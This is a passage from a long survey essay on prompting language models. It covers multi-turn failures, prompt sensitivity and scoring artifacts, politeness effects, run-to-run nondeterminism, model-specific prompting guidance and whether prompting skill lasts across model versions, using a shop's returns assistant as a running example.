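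Several studies from 2026 find that the problem persists. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users add details, revise them or ask for something else. Scores fell by up to roughly 30% compared with a single complete request. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) reports that six models, some of them old, lost previously correct behaviour in 40% to 73% of programming tasks as users added requirements over eight turns. However, the problem isn't inevitable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering, and found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. These studies use different tasks from the original study, so they don't show how much the effect has shrunk.

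Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the necessary ability but misunderstand what the user wants. The good runs in Laban and colleagues' experiment support the claim about ability. So does *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), where deleting a model's earlier replies from the conversation sometimes let it solve a problem it had been getting wrong. In some of those conversations, the model had invented a detail early on and then treated it as a fact.

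Repeating the requirements helps, but less than giving them together from the start. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the instruction one piece at a time, 65.3 when each message repeated all the earlier ones, 76.6 when a final message summed everything up, and 93.0 when it received the original instruction whole. A user whose conversation has gone wrong would therefore probably do better to start a new one with everything in the first message. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a system questions the user first and then builds one comprehensive prompt.

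This advice doesn't contradict the evidence about long prompts, because Jay's problem has five short pieces rather than 80 rules. It is less useful to the shop's owner, who can put all her own requirements in the system prompt but can't stop a customer from asking about a lamp, then mentioning that it was a gift, and only later remembering that an aunt has the order number.

### Keeping the specification outside the prompt

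A defender of the programming view can reply that nobody writes complete specifications for ordinary software either, and that if a specification had to be complete, there would be hardly any. The function `can_return` had no rule about gifts, but it is still a program. Yang and colleagues note in their own comparison that ordinary software also fails to meet customers' needs and goes wrong in unusual cases.

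That is a good reply to anyone who demands completeness, but a gap in a prompt has different consequences from a gap in a software specification. A programmer who fills a gap in a specification makes a choice that stays in the code until someone changes it. A model may fill a gap in a prompt differently for the next customer, after the developer edits an unrelated sentence, or after an update. Software engineers also have established methods for finding requirements before they build anything, whereas people who write prompts mostly add a sentence after they see a failure.

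Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a list of everything that matters, with a check for each item, and running all the checks whenever the prompt or the model changes. The developer decides separately which items to mention in the prompt. The list is then the specification, and the prompt is one means of meeting it, much as source code is. If the model is polite anyway, the shop's owner could remove "Answer politely" from the prompt and keep checking for politeness.

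They built two prompt optimisers on this principle. One rewrites the prompt as usual, but scores it by the average success rate over all 20 requirements, including any that the prompt omits. The other only chooses which requirements to include, looking for the combination with the highest average. With 19 requirements there are more than half a million combinations, so it tries only nine and uses the scores so far to choose which to try next.

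Starting from prompts with 19 requirements, the rewriting optimiser raised the average score by 5.8 points and the switching optimiser raised it by 3.8. The switching optimiser's prompts scored higher even though they stated less and were more than 40% shorter. Nearly all the improvement was in explaining code and writing product descriptions, and neither optimiser gained even one point on travel advice. The researchers ran these tests on Llama 3.3 70B, which they chose because it was weak at following instructions, and a stronger model would probably gain less.

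Developers can also reduce how much each response has to get right. *AGENTIF* recommends dividing a job into smaller tasks with shorter instructions. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for attaching each rule to the part of the text it governs. The researchers asked models to write documents under up to 80 constraints. When each constraint applied to one section, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88. When constraints applied to the whole document, no model scored above 0.85 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71, even though these prompts contained far fewer constraints. The two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't exact.

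Vasileva tested ways to reduce failures without changing the instructions. Having a model plan before writing made no consistent difference. Having it check and revise its answer, or giving it five attempts and accepting any that passed, let it handle only one or two more instructions before it failed more than half the time.

Taking the best of five attempts also requires a way to recognise a correct answer, and developers often use a second model when software can't do this. Harada and colleagues tested how reliably a model does it, using instructions for which software had already determined whether the responses complied. With ten instructions per prompt, GPT-4o judged that 65.7% of responses had followed them all, when only 21.3% had.

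## How much results depend on wording and vary between runs

If the programmer renames `days` to `elapsed` throughout `can_return`, Python's semantics guarantee that every customer gets the same answer as before. The shop's owner has no such guarantee when she replaces "Customers can return goods within 30 days" with "We accept returns for up to 30 days" in her prompt. A human assistant would probably treat the two sentences alike, but she has to test whether the model does.

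The three views of prompting lead to different expectations about wording. If prompting is communication with a skilled reader, wording should matter little as long as the meaning is clear. If a prompt is evidence about what kind of text comes next, its punctuation and tone are also evidence and could easily change the result. If people are to maintain prompts as they maintain programs, they need to be able to tidy a sentence without retesting everything.

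Prompt sensitivity is how much results change when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. Researchers usually measure it as the gap between the best and worst scores of several equivalent prompts. This gap is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of prompts tried, and chance alone can make it large in a small test. If 12 prompts each give a 70% chance of a right answer on each of 100 questions, the best will typically score about 15 points higher than the worst. Many researchers therefore also report the standard deviation of the scores, which depends less on a single bad prompt.

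### Sensitive models or rigid scoring

In the best-known early result, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing only a prompt's formatting could shift a model's score by up to 76 points on some tasks. Many researchers took such results as evidence of a basic weakness in language models.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, in whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers, and in how they asked for the answer. The team scored most of the results in two ways.

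For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method checks which option the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt, instead of reading a reply. This can go wrong if the template asks for an answer in the form "I have chosen option B", because the most likely next word is then "I", and the small probabilities left for the letters may be a poor guide to the model's choice. In the second method, the model wrote a reply and another model compared it with the correct answer.

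On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the traditional scoring method gave Gemma 2 9B scores from 25% (about chance, with four options) to 90%, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a model judged the answers instead, the average was 90% and the standard deviation only half a point. The same change made scores for the much older Llama 2 vary far less, so the improvement didn't come from newer models. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring software already recognised equivalent expressions, scores varied little between templates under either method.

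Language models can be unreliable judges, as GPT-4o was when Harada and colleagues used it to check whether responses had followed ten instructions. Here the judge had an easier task, comparing a reply with a known answer. Three students checked 3,600 of the replies, and their majority verdicts mostly matched the judge's. Agreement was lowest on questions about stories, where the students also disagreed most with each other.

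A few weeks later, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* that changing only the character between examples in a few-shot prompt had large effects. They tried 30 characters, including a new line, a comma and an ampersand. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst characters on ARC-Challenge and two other multiple-choice tests.

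| Model | MMLU (academic subjects) | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 29 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16 | 40 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | not tested | not tested |

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance can't explain gaps of this size. Su and colleagues could put any of the three smaller models in first place by choosing the character.

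The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. They changed different parts of the prompt, and Su and colleagues scored the four open models by the probabilities of the options, a method that Hua and colleagues criticise. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B averaged 61% in Su and colleagues' test and 90% with Hua and colleagues' judge. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44% and 83%. The prompts differed too, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that Su and colleagues' scoring missed many questions that the models could answer.

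GPT-4o's provider didn't supply the probabilities, so Su and colleagues used software to search its written replies for a letter. They had to write a new search pattern when the usual one failed to read the replies properly. GPT-4o scored between 61% and 79% with 28 of the 30 characters, and lower only with the colon (49%) and the question mark (33%). A question mark between examples may have confused GPT-4o, or it may have led to replies in a form that the pattern missed. Reading a sample of the replies could settle this.

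Scoring probably doesn't explain everything, because a separator also carries information. When Llama 3.1 8B had to look up an entry in a list in one task, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Measurements inside the network showed that the right entry had 25% more influence when new lines separated the entries than when spaces did. Telling Qwen which character separated the examples raised its average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%. The models seem to have had trouble identifying where one example ended and the next began, as a person might with examples joined by ampersands.

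Format still matters outside research, though. If a company's software needs a particular format, such as the bare JSON that Han and Kim asked for, it may be unable to read a correct answer in any other.

### Effects that cancel in the average

A steady average can also hide changes on individual questions. Students checked the replies for Hua and colleagues, and on 73% of questions they judged the replies to all 12 templates the same way, either all right or all wrong. On the rest, whether the model was right depended on the template. The share with full agreement was 86% for ARC-Challenge but only 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions. This measure is strict, because one differing result out of 12 counts as a disagreement.

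In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times with each prompt, at temperature zero. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with "please" on one question and 63 points more often with "I order you" on another, but its overall results with the two prompts did not differ significantly. GPT-4o mini got a majority of its 100 answers right on about 7% more of the questions with "please", but by stricter standards it showed no clear difference either.

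If dᵢ is the effect of "please" on question *i*, the average effect over n questions is

(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Positive and negative effects cancel when they depend only on how a few words happen to combine with a particular question, and not on politeness in general. Suppose that the effects average zero over all possible questions, with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is within the range that GPT-4o's results allow. The average over a random set of n questions then has a standard deviation of 15/√n, or about 1 point for 198 questions and 2 points for 50. A test with 50 questions could therefore easily show a difference of 3 or 4 points that would disappear or change direction with another 50.

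This may be what happened in *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025). GPT-4o answered 80.8% of the questions correctly when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude (for example, "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"). The gap amounts to two questions out of 50. The difference was statistically significant over ten runs, but every run used the same 50 questions. Very rude prompts would therefore probably do better again on those questions, but the test provides little evidence about any others.

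### Politeness and other supposed magic words

Dobariya and Kumar's result surprised people because a 2024 study had found that very rude prompts made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 less accurate. The same study found almost no difference for GPT-4, which scored 76.5% with the rudest prompt and 75.8% with the politest.

A larger test found that tone had little effect in either direction. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, gave 1,446 questions on six subjects to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, ten times in each of three tones. The largest difference was 3.2 points, between neutral and very rude prompts for Llama on philosophy questions. Only four of the 54 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three. When the researchers pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, no difference reached 2 points. Rude prompts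 did somewhat worse in most comparisons, so there may be a small real effect, especially for Llama, but almost any other improvement to a prompt would help more than changing its tone.

Politeness also works differently across languages. For *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 responses from five models to prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. In Spanish, all five models scored highest with blunt challenges such as "Seriously? You don't already know?" In English and Hindi, no single style was best for more than two models. According to the abstract, polite prompts improve responses by up to 11%, but this figure seems to come from the tone of earlier messages in the conversation. Llama 3 scored 0.639 out of 1 after a polite conversation in English and 0.578 after a rude one.

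These scores average eight automatic ratings, including grammar, readability and similarity to the earlier conversation, and don't measure whether the answers were true. The readability formula was designed for English, so comparisons between languages are doubtful. The study is better evidence that tone affects the style of a reply than that it affects a model's ability to solve a problem.

There is less evidence about other popular phrases. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) notes that earlier studies found gains from emotional appeals but used small sets of prompts written by hand. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports that giving a model a persona makes its answers to multiple-choice questions unstable, and cites an earlier study in which personas in system prompts didn't improve performance.

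Even "Let's think step by step" doesn't always help. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) describes adding it to prompts asking GPT-4 to rate situations involving robots. GPT-4 sometimes ignored the phrase or gave its reasons only after the rating. A firmer instruction made it reason first, but its ratings then matched people's less closely than when it was given no instruction to reason. Many current models reason before answering anyway, so the phrase makes less difference to them.

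### Why equivalent prompts get different answers

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. Each layer of a network represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, h. Let Δh be the difference between the lists for two equivalent prompts, and let p be the probability of the correct next token. For small differences,

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖∇ log p‖ × ‖Δh‖ (approximately)

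The first factor on the right is how steeply log p changes as h changes, and the second is the distance between the two representations. If the network brought equivalent prompts close enough together, their probabilities would have to be almost equal. The middle layers of image-recognition networks do something like this with pictures of the same kind of object. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero in the first layer to about 70 in the last, and the limit on the right-hand side grew too.

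The probabilities can be similar even when the limit is high, and the formula is least accurate when the distance is large. Liu and Chu scaled the image network's representations to a standard length before measuring distances, but evidently didn't do this for the language models, because some of those distances exceed 2, the maximum after scaling. Representations in language models tend to get longer from layer to layer, which may explain part of the growth. A comparison between models gives better support, because within each family, models with higher limits also tended to be more sensitive on an existing measure.

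Liu and Chu also found that typing errors moved the representation furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, while replacing one to three words with synonyms moved it least. A typing error often splits a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, whereas a synonym leaves most tokens unchanged. In most of the models, the template also affected the scores for the next token more than the question did. This fits Hua and colleagues' complaint about scoring, because the template determines whether a reply starts with "B", "Option" or "The". But Liu and Chu tested only small models, with at most 4 billion parameters, some of them from 2019.

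Larger models seem to cope well with typing errors. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 answered clinical questions about as well when the text contained three wrong letters. Alkaeed's own tests used older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on questions from medical entrance exams. In the main example, a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a 72-year-old smoker with a chronic cough, wheezing and a barrel-shaped chest. It gave the same diagnosis when the prompt used synonyms, but broke the required JSON format. When the same information appeared in a different order, it diagnosed fluid on the lungs. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows why a doctor wouldn't be reassured by an average score.

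Such tests depend on the rewording preserving the meaning. One of Alkaeed's sample substitutions replaces "auscultation" (listening to the sounds of the body) with "stethoscope", the instrument for doing it. A model that changes its answer after such a substitution may be responding to a different question. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, points out that whether two sentences mean the same often depends on context. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are equivalent only if the club isn't, for example, a tennis club. Similarly, "up to 30 days" includes the thirtieth day more clearly than "within 30 days" does. If the shop's assistant accepted a kettle on day 30 under one version of the rule and refused it under the other, it might have interpreted both versions reasonably.

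### The same prompt at temperature zero

Results can also vary between runs of the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines traced this to rounding, which depends on the order in which a server adds numbers. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ gives exactly 10²⁰. This means (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1.

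Thinking Machines traced the variation between runs to the number of other people's requests in the same batch. The shop's assistant might therefore answer the same question differently on a quiet morning and a busy evening. Many engineers used to blame parallel hardware, on the theory that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order and the numbers get added in whatever order they arrive, but the company found that the calculations for a typical model don't depend on which core finishes first. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's point that the batch effect occurs on ordinary processors as well as on graphics chips.

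Usually the rounding makes no difference, because one token is well ahead of the rest. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding error can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text. This is more likely to happen at some point in a long reply.

Thinking Machines published the code it used to get identical outputs across runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, used that code to build a repeatable mode. Developers can use such a mode if they run an open model themselves, but with a closed model they have to rely on the provider.

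Meincke and colleagues' results suggest how much answers can still vary at temperature zero. With a prompt that specified the answer format, GPT-4o was right in all 100 runs on about 30% of the questions, and in most runs on just under half. So on roughly one question in six, it was usually right but sometimes wrong. Meincke and colleagues describe the 30% as barely better than guessing, which would get 25% of the questions right. This comparison understates GPT-4o's performance, since someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never get the same question right 100 times in a row.

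Without the instruction about format, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in every run fell by 9 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's share fell by 12. The share that they got right in most runs hardly changed. The instruction seems to have made their answers more consistent without making the models any better at science.

### Repeatable, robust and correct

A system is repeatable if it answers the same prompt the same way every time, robust to wording if it gives the same answers equally often to equivalent prompts, and correct if its answers are right. It can have any one of these properties without the others. Suppose two customers want to return kettles they bought exactly 30 days ago, which the shop allows. One writes "Can I return a kettle I bought 30 days ago?" and the other writes "I bought a kettle 30 days ago. Can I send it back?" The table gives invented rates at which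 four different assistants accept the return.

| Assistant | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0% |
| Depends on wording | 100% | 0% |
| Depends on chance | 50% | 50% |

The last two assistants are both right half the time, but they need different tests. Sending the first wording 50 times will quickly reveal the assistant that depends on chance, but the one that depends on wording will look perfect. Sending each wording once will reveal the one that depends on wording, but the one that depends on chance will give matching answers half the time. Neither test will reveal the assistant that is always wrong unless the owner has already decided what the right answer is.

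Making an assistant's replies repeatable doesn't make them correct. Suppose an assistant that answers customers begins its replies with "Yes" or "Sorry", and the two are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, on a server with no rounding differences, it would always choose whichever was slightly more likely. Customers who used the same wording would all get the same answer, but a small change, such as an added "please", could reverse it for everyone who wrote that way. The owner would see consistent replies and have no sign that the opposite answer had been almost as likely.

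## Whether prompting knowledge outlasts the model it was learned on

Suppose the shop's owner tests her wording until the assistant handles kettles and lamps well. A few months later the vendor releases a better model, and she has to work out how much of what she learned still applies. Programmers rarely have this problem with a programming language. `<=` means the same in today's Python as it did in the 1990s. If prompting is programming, prompting knowledge should last in the same way. If a prompt elicits what the model learned in training, advice should go out of date when the training changes. If prompting is communication, the general skill should last, but habits that suited one model may not.

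### Guidance for one model at a time

Anthropic's prompting documentation covers 16 current models, and nine separate guides describe how particular models differ from their predecessors. Some of Anthropic's advice, such as being explicit about the output, applies to all current models. But if a technique names a model, Anthropic tells developers to treat it as measured on that model, and to check it on their own evaluations (test cases with a way of scoring the replies) before using it on another. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section on reviewing instructions that developers wrote for the previous two models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

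According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI similarly told developers to start afresh with the smallest prompt that did the job, and only then to adjust the details using representative examples. OpenAI recommends comparing a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, with its predecessor on representative work at the same settings.

Some prompts still work when the model changes. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic expects prompts for Fable 5 to perform well on Fable 5.1 unchanged, apart from a handful of differences. The guides contain few measurements, so a developer can't tell from them whether a difference will affect one reply in five or one in five hundred.

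### Instructions that stopped helping

Many instructions correct a habit of one model. Some earlier Claude models tended to report their findings during long jobs, so developers added lines such as "hold all findings for the final response". Fable 5.1 already writes fewer updates, and with that line in the prompt its users may see nothing for minutes. Anthropic advises deleting such lines before adding any request for updates. Similarly, Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that Astra writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests revisiting prompts that ask it to be concise.

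Other instructions were always a compromise. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, used to have a rule against writing comments, the notes programmers leave in code for human readers. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that older models often wrote incorrect comments, so the company accepted a rule that would sometimes be wrong, for instance when complicated code needed a long explanation. Newer models have better judgment about comments, and the prompt now tells them to match the comments and style of the surrounding code.

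One of the major discoveries of early prompting was that GPT-3 answered better when asked to write out its steps. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that telling this model to explain its internal reasoning in the reply can trigger a refusal, after which the weaker Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Reasoning still helps, and Fable 5 does it without being asked, but Anthropic runs safety software that blocks attempts to extract that reasoning. Knowledge of language and of the model's abilities would not have been enough to predict this restriction.

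Long instructions can also do harm as a whole. Developers often keep a "skill", a reusable file of instructions for one kind of job. Anthropic says that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. OpenAI, in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, likewise advises developers to revisit theirs. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, mentions a reviewer whose skill for making slides gave terrible results with Fable until he deleted much of it. Breunig suspects that newer models, though smarter, have trouble with old skills because they follow instructions more faithfully, including details that the author never meant strictly.

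The right amount of instruction depends on the model, even within one product. Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Opus 5 and Fable 5 and found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, but it kept the long version for weaker models. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* found that the prompt for Opus had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830, or 514 with the memory feature off, while Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received 2,094 words.

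The 80% figure is good evidence that most of the text was unnecessary for what the evaluations measured, but weaker evidence about anything they didn't measure. Han and Kim's study of prompt optimisers showed how a change can break a rule that no score measures. The 80% figure also concerns general programming advice, much of which a model can learn in training. It therefore doesn't show that the shop's owner can delete 80% of her returns policy.

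### Control outside the prompt

Developers now control some behaviour through settings they send with the prompt. The most important is effort, which governs how much a model reasons before it replies. Fable 5.2 has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. In Anthropic's testing, telling the model to answer without deliberating didn't stop it from reasoning at medium effort or above. At high effort, the default, it reasons before almost every reply, even to a greeting. A developer who wants quicker replies to easy questions has to lower the effort level.

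The effort setting barely changes the length of replies on Fable 5.2, so developers control length through the prompt. OpenAI offers a separate verbosity setting for this, so what belongs in the prompt differs between companies.

Instructions to reason can still work when a model's reasoning setting is off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* recommends asking that model to think or to outline its steps when reasoning effort is set to "none", the default. Much the same technique worked on GPT-3. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* reports that OpenAI also suggested reinforcing step-by-step reasoning in prompts for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that short prompts about the desired outcome usually work better than long ones about the process.

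Part of prompting has thus become software configuration, where a developer chooses from a fixed list of values. But knowledge of the settings goes out of date too. The same effort level can mean a different amount of reasoning on another model, and Fable 5.2 at low effort scored close to Fable 5.1 at higher levels. Anthropic therefore tells developers to compare the levels again for each model. A developer who lowers the effort to save money may also have to change her prompt, because Fable 5.2 is more likely to stop before it has finished a long job at low and medium effort. Anthropic suggests adding an instruction to keep going.

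### Successive versions of Claude's system prompt

Breunig compared the system prompts that Anthropic wrote for the Claude apps with Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The older prompt specified how many calls the model should make to tools such as web search: one for a single fact, three to five for medium tasks, and five to ten for deeper research. The newer prompt replaces these numbers with a single sentence, "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more." Breunig thinks Claude may have followed the older numbers too literally.

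Other parts grew, including a one-line definition of private financial details that became much longer as it gained exceptions for rent, budgets and savings goals. Anthropic also added an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig followed instructions like this through four versions of Opus and found that many disappeared as Anthropic trained the habits out of its models. Sometimes a habit came back, as "honestly" did, and Anthropic restored the instruction, so an old prompting tip can become useful again.

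Fable 5's prompt discouraged bullet points several times without giving a general reason, and Breunig partly blames this for dense paragraphs that read like lists with the bullets taken out. The new prompt allows bullets where they make things clearer, and explains that formatting can seem too formal in a friendly chat. This fits the argument that a reason helps a reader apply a rule sensibly. But the model changed along with the prompt, so if the writing did improve, the comparison can't show which change improved it.

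Not every edit to a system prompt reflects a change in the model. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that a long new section on lyrics appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. He also found that Anthropic doesn't publish all the instructions the model receives. When he asked Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentions, it described detailed rules and attributed them to an unpublished part of its prompt.

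### Training a model to ignore wording

If developers could train models to respond to a prompt's meaning and ignore its phrasing, much prompting knowledge would become unnecessary. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) tried this with four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, two with about a billion parameters or fewer and two with 8 billion. He trained them on 48 datasets, each with several human-written wordings of the same task, and tested them on 11 datasets covering other kinds of task.

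Training adjusts each weight in the direction that makes the right answer more likely. Sadrieh found that different wordings of the same question often push a weight in opposite directions. In the smallest Llama model, this happened with at least two wordings for 57% of the weights. Ordinary training averages the adjustments, so they partly cancel, and about a fifth of their overall size is lost.

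His main method, Prompt-TIES, first discards the smallest adjustments for each wording. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining adjustments and averages only those with the same sign as the sum. In an invented example, three wordings produce adjustments of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3 to one weight. An ordinary average would change the weight by +0.2. The sum is positive, so Prompt-TIES ignores the −0.3 and changes the weight by +0.45.

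To measure the effect, Sadrieh calculated how much the score on each question varied between wordings. If a question has scores s₁ to sₖ under k wordings, and their average is s̄, the variance is

v = [(s₁ − s̄)² + … + (sₖ − s̄)²] / k

A question that the model gets right with every wording has a variance of 0, and one that it gets right with half of them has 0.25. He averaged the variance over the questions that the model could answer with at least one wording. On the two small models, Prompt-TIES and a variant of it roughly halved the variance compared with other training methods. Accuracy fell somewhat on the Llama model but not on the Qwen model. On the 8-billion-parameter models, which he trained by adjusting only a small set of added weights, the advantage disappeared.

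Even on the small models, the method did little to reduce the gap in average score between the best and worst wordings. Across all the training methods, that gap still ranged from 34% of the average score on the larger Llama model to 57% on the smaller one. In one of the examples Sadrieh inspected, the model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same incorrect answer to every wording.

Sadrieh used small models and didn't test the reinforcement learning that current assistants go through, so the thesis can't show how far a large company could get. It does offer a rare measurement of whether knowledge about wording carries over from one model to another. The same wording worked best for both small models on only about 30% of tasks. The tasks had six wordings on average, so chance alone would produce a match on roughly one in six. Knowing the best wording for one model therefore helped only a little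 with the other.

### Does skill at prompting still matter?

Some of the people who build these tools think prompting skill is becoming less important. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in a July 2026 interview that the skill is now "less about prompt engineering" and more about finding "a hard task that seems a little bit too hard" and giving Claude a way to check its work (quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Head Of Anthropic’s Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important*). He thinks people look for "one weird trick" that doesn't exist, and that experienced engineers often fail by trying to make the model do a task exactly as they would have. Eric Provencher of OpenAI similarly says in *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026) that "overly specific guidance can now hinder results where it previously helped".

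Both men work for companies that benefit if their products seem easy to use, but the changes to Claude Code's prompt support what they say. In Cherny's own example, he asked Claude to rewrite Anthropic's desktop app in another programming language, run the old and new versions, compare screenshots pixel by pixel, and not stop until it was done. However, the prompt was short because the old app already specified what he wanted in complete detail, and comparing screenshots tested the result. The shop's owner, by contrast, has no finished assistant for a model to copy.

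A prompt writer still has to say what she wants, however good the model is. Suppose two shops use the same model with the same prompt, but one gives store credit for gifts returned without a receipt and the other refuses them. The model receives the same text in both shops, so it will treat their customers alike, and one owner will get the wrong result. Better training can't fix this, because it can't tell the model which policy each shop has. The model could do better only by asking the owners or looking the policy up.

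Greater ability may even increase the need to explain. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out that Claude has to guess what the user wants whenever the prompt doesn't cover something, and that bigger jobs involve more guesses. A model that drafts one reply to a customer may make one guess about gift returns, while a model that redesigns the whole returns process will make dozens of guesses, some depending on earlier ones. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* says that it still helps to explain the situation and agree on what a strong final result looks like.

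Cherny would probably accept most of this. When Claude struggles, he recommends better prompting, a skill, or access to the information it lacks. In February, Willison (2026) quoted him explaining why Anthropic still hires developers: "Someone has to prompt the Claudes". He objects to clever phrasing and excessive detail, but an owner who avoids both still has to decide what happens to the lamp.

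### What has lasted since 2020

The prompting advice that has lasted is mostly about the task and what the prompt's author knows about it, while most of what has expired made up for a weakness in the models of its time.

| Technique | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making clear what result is wanted | Still standard advice |
| Supplying facts and reasons the model lacks | Still standard advice, especially for long jobs |
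| Testing on realistic cases | Still necessary, and again for each new model |
| Laying out a prompt like a web page or other document | Unnecessary with assistant models |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Mostly replaced by effort settings |
| Repeating important instructions | Anthropic has removed repetition from Claude Code's prompt |
| Giving the model a role | Out of favour for a time, then back in OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 |
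| Including worked examples | Disputed |

Anthropic used to consider examples the most important part of explaining a tool to Claude, but now finds that they limit what the model tries. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar says the model is "actually more imaginative than the examples we give it". Willison reports, based on a conversation with the Claude Code team, that adding examples to a system prompt is no longer best practice for Fable 5 or Opus 4.8.

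Anthropic put a new example in Fable 5.1's system prompt to show how Claude should avoid drawing copyrighted characters. In it, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude recognises Sonic, declines, and offers an axolotl on a skateboard instead. Willison sent Fable 5.1 the parent's request and got almost exactly the same reply, including the axolotl. The example showed the model when to decline, but it also determined the replacement, which Anthropic presumably meant to leave to the model.

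## What a prompt can make a fixed model do in principle

Much prompting advice goes out of date because companies keep changing their models' weights. Suppose instead that the shop's owner has a model whose weights never change, and that it has refused to take back a kettle on day 30 with every prompt she has tried. She may not have found the right wording yet, or there may be none. She can't learn which is true from another failed attempt, but sometimes she could from a proof.

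Theorems about what prompts can do while the weights stay fixed differ widely, mostly because they assume different networks and different kinds of prompt. Some make prompts look all-powerful, and others make them look weak. A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens, while a soft prompt consists of vectors, which are lists of numbers. A network converts every token it reads into a vector, so a researcher with access to the network can supply vectors directly, including ones that match no text.

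### Which outputs some prompt can reach

Control engineers ask which states they can bring a machine to by choosing its inputs, and they call these states the reachable set. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, apply the idea to language models. Let x be a text that is already fixed, such as a customer's message, and let u be a prompt placed before it. The reachable set for prompts of up to k tokens is

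Rₖ(x) = { y : for some u of at most k tokens, the model outputs y after reading u and then x }

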